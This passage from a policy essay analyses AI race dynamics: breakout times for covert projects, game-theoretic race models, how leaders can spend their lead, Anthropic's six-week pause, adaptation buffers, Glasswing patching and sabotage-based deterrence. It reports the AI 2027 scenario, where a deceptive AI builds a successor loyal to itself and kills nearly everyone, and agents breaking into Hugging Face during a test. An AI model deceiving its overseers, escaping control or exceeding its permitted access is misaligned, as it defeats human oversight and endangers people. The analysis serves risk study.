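A hidden project might stop well short of superintelligence, because a system somewhat better than the legal ones could help with weapons design or hacking and would be less likely than a superintelligence to escape its owners' control. It would also take less time to build than the system in the published estimate. Early in the deal, when the legal ceiling is low, a secret project might build such a system within a few years.

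### Why other forecasts are so much shorter

*Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead over China at about eight months. The hidden project that the AI Futures Project describes would probably also be Chinese, but it would need at least fifteen times as long to reach superintelligence. The forecasts below differ mainly in what they assume the follower can still get from others.

| Estimate | Delay | Main assumption |
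|---|---|---|
| Current American lead over China | About 8 months | Chinese companies can copy American research and models, and can still get new chips |
| Yudkowsky's forecast for five more actors to catch up | 2 years | Chips and algorithms keep improving and spreading |
| Parshall's formula with a hundredth of the compute, at today's rates | 3.3 years | Algorithms improve threefold a year, and better chips remain available |
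| The same formula at Rahman's restricted rates | 9.9 years | Algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, and chips hardly improve |
| AI Futures Project | Over 10 years | The project has a fixed stock of chips, research slows, and the deal starts before AI automates coding |

Kokotajlo argues in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the eight-month figure would be a fair guide during a deal only if American companies continued in secret and Chinese ones could steal or copy their results.

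Yudkowsky's estimate of two years and the AI Futures Project's estimate of a decade are closer than they look, because they rest on different assumptions. Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress and keep new chips away from hidden projects, and Yudkowsky assumed neither. Without the algorithmic slowdown, the formula gives three to six years for the hidden project in Plan A to reach superintelligence.

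If a deal controls chips but does little to limit research, that range seems a better planning figure than a decade. A decade is reasonable if governments act at least a year before superintelligence, cut algorithmic progress by about half and keep the strongest models from being stolen. If they act only after AI has automated most research, a hidden project could finish in less than four years, and a major discovery or a stolen model could shorten that further.

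## How much time can a cautious leader afford to spend?

A leader that has no agreement with its rivals can still slow down, but only until one of them catches up. A company four months ahead, for example, can spend up to four months on safety work, in one long pause or several short ones, and still be first. After that, it has no more time to spare unless it pulls ahead again. The benefit of waiting depends on what the company can learn in that time, and a company that minds falling behind more will be less willing to wait.

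### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

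A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Each team then picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its advantage Δ over the second team:

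s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays only if s is greater than Δ/e, so that is as careful as the leader can afford to be.

The leader's safety is therefore proportional to its lead, and a given lead allows more caution when the rivalry is milder. If e is one half, the leader can be twice as careful as it could against a bitter enemy, because the second team would rather let a careful rival win than take a large risk itself.

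Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each chooses s = µ/(en), again capped at 1. If each knows only its own capability x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 2, so the largest possible difference in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

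| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

These percentages follow from the chosen µ and are not forecasts, so the pattern is more useful. Enmity raises the risk, and extra teams usually do too. But extra teams can make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

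Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead, because a leader who can see a close rival cuts its precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. AI companies are probably nearest to the last column, since anyone can test the models they release, although they can still hide unreleased ones.

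*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the result about knowledge. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. In this later model, a lead in performance only raises the chance of winning, and a small lead raises it more when the race is more decisive. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, open information makes the race safer than private information does, unless the race is highly decisive.

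A developer who expects the first superintelligence to settle everything is in a highly decisive race, where openness is most dangerous. One who expects AI to bring a series of temporary advantages has more reason to be open about its progress, particularly if it is well ahead.

Both models leave out time. Their teams choose a level of safety once, and cannot pause, learn something and choose again. They also cannot copy each other's safety methods, so a follower cannot become safer by using a leader's work.

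### What different amounts of time allow

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) matched safety strategies to the amount of time that political support could provide. Misalignment here means an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety research and a slow, controlled increase in AI ability. The AI 2040 scenario also has a Plan A, of similar length. Under Plan B, the United States government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. Plan C needs only a leading company willing to spend its own lead of two to nine months. The company would aim to hand the remaining safety work over to AI systems quickly, even if the handover was "janky". In Plan D, the company gives little support, and a small internal team does what it can with a limited share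 of the computing power.

The leading American companies are at most about two months apart, which is at the short end of Plan C's range. A company tied with a rival has almost no time to spend if it acts alone. Plan B isn't feasible without further action, because the American lead over China is usually less than a year. The government would have to lengthen that lead, for example by restricting chips or preventing theft, and stop American companies from racing one another.

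*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates what could depend on a lead of months. In autumn 2027, an AI system does most of the research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and a Chinese rival is about two months behind. OpenBrain's staff find evidence that the system is misaligned, and the story then splits into two endings.

The scenario AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain makes superficial fixes and continues because it fears losing its lead. The system designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and confirms that the system has been deceptive. OpenBrain shuts it down and rebuilds from an older model whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but a very small group ends up with enormous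 power.

Two months would not have been enough for all that work. In the second ending, the American government also gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' computing power, which keeps the company ahead while it rebuilds. The good outcome therefore depends on a leader willing to use up its lead and a government able to extend it. The scenario is fiction, so it cannot show that two months of careful work would be enough to find a hidden fault in a real system.

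### The value of a month when AI does the research

If AI systems speed up research, a four-month lead can equal years of progress at today's pace. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and algorithms currently improve threefold a year. The table shows how much progress the lead represents if research runs at today's speed, five times faster or ten times faster, and how much remains after the leader pauses for a month.

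| Research speed | Progress in a four-month lead, at today's pace | Leader's advantage in algorithmic efficiency | Advantage after a one-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 months | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5× | 20 months | 6.2-fold | 3.9-fold |
| 10× | 40 months | 39-fold | 16-fold |

If AI progress is ten times as fast as today, a one-month pause gives up ten months' worth of progress at today's pace and more than half of the leader's efficiency advantage. But if AI systems also do the safety research, and it speeds up equally, the leader can do as much safety work in that month as human researchers would do in ten.

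Safety work may speed up less than the rest of AI development. People still need time to read results, argue about them and decide whether to continue, and some experiments can't be sped up. A government that now needs three months to pass an emergency rule will still need about three months. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even if AI systems do all the alignment research, it matters how much time they have at each stage before the next, more capable system arrives.

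The lead may also grow. A follower four months behind reaches automated research four months after the leader. By then, a leader moving at five times today's speed has made another 20 months' worth of progress. If the follower has fewer chips and moves at only half the leader's speed, it needs eight months to make the same progress, so the four-month lead has grown to eight months.

All this favours saving most of the lead until automated research is close. An early pause uses up months that would be more useful later, and it leaves researchers studying models that are less like the dangerous ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well. Amodei compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Studying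 current models is more useful, and an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk.

Saving the lead for later is also risky, because a company may not recognise the right time to use it until that time has passed. A rival could also catch up while the company waits, leaving it with no lead.

Companies disagree about whether the acceleration has begun. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its internal measure of ability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score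 to more computing power and investment.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory may need a lot of help from AI just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in between.

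Outside measurements suggest that the answer lies between the two positions. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose about twice as fast between spring and autumn 2026 as it had before. Some of that speedup probably came from larger training runs, so it doesn't show that research itself is twice as fast. A four-month lag today probably equals four to eight months of progress at the earlier pace, well short of the 20 months in the example.

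### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of its next model is a rare public case of a leader giving up some of its lead. The company put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Constantin reported that more than 100 staff were also moving to safety work.

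Amodei justifies the decision by comparing the six-week delay with the lead. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China.

The AI Futures Project thinks the decision delays dangerous abilities much less than this suggests. Its median estimate is a delay of two to three days, though the team suspects this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic has postponed one training run without stopping its other research, so its staff can keep testing algorithms and improving existing models. When they start the run, they can use better methods than they had in November.

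By the same reasoning, Anthropic may not have given up much of its lead. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and was moving its chips to later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third noted that safety problems had also forced OpenAI to slow down by about as much this autumn. If so, Anthropic would have lost little ground to that rival.

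A short delay may still have been worthwhile. Six weeks spent on security could protect a lead of many months from theft. The estimate of two to three days measures only when dangerous abilities arrive and leaves out whether the company is better prepared for them.

Anthropic also promised that, for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving AI abilities. Amodei proposes a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. This wait could matter more than the training delay because it would recur with each new model, at the stage when AI does much of the research.

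Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty.

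Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because several generations of models each have to wait. It is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he wants. If the delay grew in proportion to the 60-day result, a one-year delay would require waits of nearly six months.

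Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day promise is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop because slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour does not help. Even if six more generations of models were each delayed by the full 14 days, and nobody did any useful work during the delays, the total would be only 12 weeks.

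Anthropic had given up time before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei says the company held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons. But a company can still use an unreleased model for research, so the delay may have reduced Anthropic's sales without much reducing its technical lead. OpenAI paused some of its own training after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic, by contrast, describes its six weeks as a precaution.

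### Can a less careful rival justify any race?

In both essays, Amodei argues that if careful developers stop, others will build the technology anyway. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in the second essay, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues in the first that abandoning the technology would either lose its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He therefore wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, with government support where competition law makes that difficult, and then to seek wider coordination.

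A reader of StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on this reasoning. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if a careful company builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if any other company does. If only the careful company stops, the chance of a good outcome then seems to fall by 20 percentage points.

That overstates the case, because the careful company might not win. If it has a one-in-three chance of finishing first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 per cent to about 67. But adding another strong competitor may make every company hurry. If this lowers each one's chance of achieving a good outcome by more than seven points, the careful company does more harm than good by racing.

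Also, anyone can make this argument. Two companies can each believe that they have an 80 per cent chance of success and that their rival has only a 60 per cent chance. At least one of them is wrong, but both will continue, each citing the other as its reason. A state could use the same reasoning to justify racing another state that it distrusts.

Anthropic has a financial reason to find the argument convincing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small lead in frontier models might not bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and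 alliances.

Amodei replies that Anthropic's strategy is to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, rather than to rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The strategy works best when Anthropic leads, although Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. Since Amodei accepts that the strategy still works to some extent from second place, Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead.

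A better defence is that fear of a less careful rival justifies only as much speed as the company needs to stay ahead of that rival. A company with a four-month lead that refuses to spend any of it is going faster than its own argument justifies. Outsiders can check this by asking how large a company thinks its lead is, how much of it the company has spent, and what evidence would make it stop. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that is a much stricter condition than finding that a particular model needs another three months of work.

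Fear of a rival is also a good reason to support limits that apply to everyone. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

The case for racing China is also weaker if, as Kokotajlo argues, an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too. One reason, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is that they would have less capable American models to learn from. If Chinese companies moved at half their usual speed during an American pause, a six-month lead would last a year, but nobody has measured how much they would slow down.

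Lifland would use the lead differently from Amodei. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. The risk of trying is limited, because American companies could restart before China caught up. But pausing today would use up months of the lead that might be far more valuable once AI does the research.

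## Can the delay be used to prepare defences instead?

A leader that slows down can use the time to make its own models safer. Meanwhile, everyone else can prepare for what followers will soon be able to do, for example by repairing software or stockpiling protective equipment. Some researchers think this preparation is the best use of a delay, because they doubt that anyone can hold back the spread of a dangerous ability for more than a few years.

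### The argument for adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, separates policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. A government can watch the frontier by concentrating on the few projects with enormous numbers of chips. But to keep terrorists from getting AI help with engineering smallpox, it has to control every model above a certain level, and reaching that level gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium.

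Toner therefore treats the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer can begin before any model has the ability, if researchers can clearly see it coming. If they give W months of warning, the ability spreads L months after it reaches the frontier, and the defences take D months to build, people are exposed for D − (W + L) months. With three months of warning, a five-month lag and defences that take a year, that is four months.

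Better forecasting increases W, and keeping new models private for a while increases L. Toner supports both and objects only to trying to restrict a fixed ability indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling development becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

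Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, recommend a similar policy but expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools, and they make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, points out that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was still only somewhat enforceable, and only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Chips are a comparable bottleneck for training a large model, but not for using a small one that people have already downloaded.

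### What Project Glasswing repaired

The clearest test so far of using the delay to prepare defences began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to the selected defenders in Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues credit these defenders with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it, and repairs have been much slower than discoveries.

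Anthropic publishes detailed figures only for its own search of open-source software. Openwall (2026) quoted the figures for May, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) quoted those for August, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) quoted those for November.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share of reports patched |
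|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 26 August | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 18% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The security company VulnCheck uses a lower count of repairs. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), only 15 of the 217 had been marked as fixed since early September. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has its own commercial interest.

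The count of 217 leaves out many repairs. According to KIberblick, the figure of 629 includes flaws that maintainers patched without answering Anthropic's report. That figure may be slightly too high, because Anthropic's dashboard (2026) counts any patch that arrives after a report, whether or not the report prompted it. Neither number includes repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* mentions a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic also claims to have fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These private repairs may well be the larger part of the benefit, but outsiders can't check them.

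The main bottleneck is a shortage of people. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company does not have enough people to check the rest. It has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. Claude also tends to overstate severity. It rated 91.5 per cent of one group of flaws as critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

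Between late August and early November, maintainers patched about three of the reported flaws a day. At that pace, patching the remaining 4,458 would take about four years. Many may not need a patch, and maintainers probably repair the worst first, but four years is far longer than any plausible buffer. Sending a proposed repair with each report may help. Trail of Bits, a security company that writes many of its own fixes, has reported 2,036 potential bugs, and open-source projects have accepted 466 of its fixes, equal to nearly a quarter of the bugs reported.

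When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the buffer for building complete attacks had lasted less than five months, near the short end of the four- to seven-month lag that AISI measured. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that Anthropic's restrictions wasted part of this time, since most defenders could not use the best model while attackers could download one nearly as good. Anthropic did not widen access until October, when it merged Glasswing into a system of three access tiers, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Wider access would have uncovered more flaws, though, and maintainers already had more than they could handle. Z.ai has since added to their backlog with its own ledger, which eWeek says lists 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

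### How quickly attackers can use a published fix

Even a security fix can help attackers until it reaches users. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the repaired version, a delay that security researchers call the patch gap. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. Using only information that was public at the time, the model built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours. A malicious website could have used such an attack to read files on a visitor's computer.

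The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including experiments to build a realistic test environment, so a first attempt would cost an attacker more than $1,000. They spent around $100,000 more on similar attacks against Google Chrome. Those all failed, although the researchers think a newer open-weight model might succeed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied partly on a separate flaw that Mozilla has since repaired. The researchers make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

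Defenders therefore have much less time once an ability has spread. Before August, they could publish a fix and expect only skilled attackers, or those with access to a restricted model, to exploit the flaw before users had updated. Now they may have a day or two. Firefox and Chrome ship updates weekly, so a fix published just after one update could leave users exposed for about five days, even if the attacker needs two days to prepare. Other software is patched far more slowly. A Moody's study reported by Infosecurity Magazine found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, points out that a fix often has to pass from the maintainer to a distributor or vendor, and then to whoever runs the affected system.

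Defenders would therefore do better to use a buffer to speed up updates than to repair a list of known flaws, because faster updates also help against flaws that future models find. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. This could push maintainers to work faster, but any flaw still unrepaired when its details are published would become easier to attack.

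So far the known damage is limited. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. That could mean defenders fixed the important ones in time, or that most were never useful to attackers. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise with October's rush of critical flaws, including some in the PHP programming language. Lambert also reads reports of overworked emergency responders as a sign that the system is working.

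### Defence takes longer in biology

A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency authorisation, which was exceptionally fast, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A five-month buffer would end before a similar effort produced an authorised vaccine.

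Biological defences have to be ready before anyone knows which pathogen an attacker will choose. Toner, who is not a specialist, gives some rough examples: stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Governments could start all of these without waiting for a particular model. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer period had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving meaningful help. If that was right, governments have had more than a year to prepare.

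Unlike hackers, biological attackers need materials and laboratory skill as well as a model, and suppliers can refuse suspicious orders. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that downloaded models escape monitoring, so these physical obstacles matter more as models spread. But stopping nine attacks in ten might not be nearly enough in biology, because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. The same rate would be a great success in software, since society can survive thousands of successful hacks.

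### Does resilience work against superintelligence?

Toner limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would protect against machines smarter than humans. Toner also doubts the buffer would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years.

There are two good reasons for the first limit. A system that might escape its developers is dangerous as soon as the leader builds it, so L is zero and defenders have only the warning time W. Defenders would also lack a better model than the one they face. They can use a frontier model against a criminal with an open-weight model, but if a frontier model acted against its own developers, they would have only weaker models or copies of the one they no longer trust. Resilience might still help against a system not much more capable than human experts, because well-maintained software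 would give it fewer places to copy itself.

If the leader built a superintelligence it could control, the lag would become useful again, because the leader could use that system to prepare defences before a less careful follower built its own. But this depends on solving the control problem first, so resilience can't replace that work.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a threshold after which ordinary defences stop working. They argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no level of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, each generation of AI gives warning of the next, and institutions can keep adapting. They also think people can keep AI under control without drastic policies, and that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse. On whether the world is prepared for catastrophic risks, Narayanan writes in his World Bank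 slides, "We have work to do but we're on track."

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's impacts may start gradually and then speed up, and that controlling AI may take technical breakthroughs. It accepts that the policy conclusions of the view it criticises may still be correct, because defenders cannot safely slow down while attackers speed up. The two sides can therefore agree on strengthening defences but disagree about whether that is enough.

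The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, so abilities can arrive abruptly. Known harm has grown more slowly, which is the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor expect because organisations take a long time to adopt new technology. But slow adoption also delays defence. A hospital may take months to install an update, while a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

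Their argument is convincing for misuse, where defenders have so far had at least a few months before each new ability spread. It is much weaker for superintelligence, because gradual progress with controllable systems does not show that people could control a system far more capable than themselves. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), some of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose assume that AI stays under human control. Those measures would offer little protection if it did not.

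## Can agreements, threats or force stop a less careful actor in time?

Where defences are not enough, as with a superintelligence that nobody controls, a government has to stop the dangerous project before it succeeds. It needs time to discover the project, decide on a response and carry it out, and the total must be shorter than the breakout time:

detection + decision + action < breakout time

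Daley recommends that the parties to an agreement settle in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. They would then decide how to respond more quickly, but the time they have to decide depends on the kind of breakout.

A hidden training run probably leaves the most time to stop it. In Parshall's example of a two-year run spread over 131 small sites, 2,650 random inspections a year give a 95 per cent chance of discovering the run before it ends. The table shows how the chance of a timely discovery falls as the response gets slower.

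| Time needed to decide and act | Latest useful discovery | Chance of discovery by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Month 23 | 94% |
| 6 months | Month 18 | 89% |
| 12 months | Month 12 | 78% |
| 18 months | Month 6 | 53% |

Police can raid a site within days, so a government acting on its own territory loses little by waiting for proof. Sanctions against another state may take years to work, if they work at all. Finding and closing one site also removes less than 1 per cent of the project's chips, so governments need time to trace most of the other sites too.

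If a state openly left an agreement, other states would know without having to detect it, but they might have very little time to act if its large data centres were intact. With 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as many as OpenAI had in 2025, the state could repeat Grok 4's training run in about nine days. Building superintelligence would take far more than one such run, unless the agreement had stopped development just short of it.

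Stolen weights can reduce the breakout time to almost nothing. If the model is already dangerous, the thief only has to load it onto suitable chips, and the victim may not notice the theft for months. In that case no response is fast enough, so the developer has to prevent the theft. If the thief still needs to do research with the stolen model, other governments may have a year or more to find and seize the chips.

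### Denial and punishment

Governments would rather discourage an attempt than rush to stop it. MIRI's essay on covert projects describes two ways to do this, drawing on *Refining MAIM*, an earlier analysis by a MIRI colleague. Deterrence by denial convinces an actor that the attempt will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that the consequences will be too severe.

In the inspection model that Parshall uses, with p as the chance of getting caught, a rational actor cheats when

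p × penalty < (1 − p) × gain

Suppose a government that cheats has a 70 per cent chance of getting caught, and it values success at 10 and the penalty at 2. Its expected gain of 3 exceeds its expected penalty of 1.4, so it cheats. Its rivals could deter it by raising the penalty above 4.3, or by raising the chance of catching it above 83 per cent.

If inspectors arrive only after the developer has copied the finished model, the government suffers the penalty but keeps the gain. At the same 70 per cent, the penalty would then have to exceed 14.3 to deter it, so late detection weakens the threat as well as the response.

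A government's decision to cheat depends as much on its beliefs as on the actual stakes and odds. If it sees only an even chance that its rivals will carry out their threat, it will give the penalty half as much weight. A government that expects superintelligence to escape its control has little reason to cheat, but one that expects a rival to cheat first may think it could lose everything by waiting.

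### Sabotage between rivals

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, described a form of deterrence that needs no treaty, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

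*Can the U.S. and China deny AI* separates this proposal into a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is that states will sabotage one another's projects because they cannot let a rival win. The recommendation is that governments should encourage such sabotage, since a state that cannot reach superintelligence alone has to develop AI on terms its rivals will accept. That would slow development and keep any one country or company from dominating the rest.

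The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened. Sabotage is instead mainly deterrence by denial, so it has to happen before the project finishes.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Every leading company is trying to build the most capable AI, and no obvious feature distinguishes a bid for dominance from an ordinary new model. A state could therefore attack normal business by acting too early, or miss its chance by waiting for proof. Supporters answer that governments should announce a clear escalation ladder and prepare plans for an attack. Rivals would then know what to expect after each step, but someone would still have to define the first step. *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposal needs changes before it meets the conditions for deterrence.

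A rival's progress is also hard to see, which weakens deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that progress in compute, chips and data centres alone probably does not accurately forecast superintelligence. The history of followers supports this, since an analyst who judged Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 by their training compute would have badly misjudged one of them.

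According to AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States and China to observe each other, communicate and verify what the other is doing. That is a reasonable answer, but it gives up much of the appeal of a system that needs no agreement, because states that let rivals verify their AI projects have already negotiated most of an arms control deal.

Progress might also be too fast for either side to respond. If automated research took a project from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few weeks, leaders would have to interpret uncertain intelligence reports and order an attack within days. One proposal is for states to develop effective sabotage techniques beforehand, which would shorten the time needed to carry out an attack but not the time needed to decide on one.

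The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo warns that Chinese missile strikes on data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily escalate into a world war. The MAIM proposal includes building data centres in remote areas so that an attack would kill fewer people, but a nuclear power might still treat any missile strike on its territory as an act of war. A cyberattack is less provocative, but the victim may be able to repair the damage and continue.

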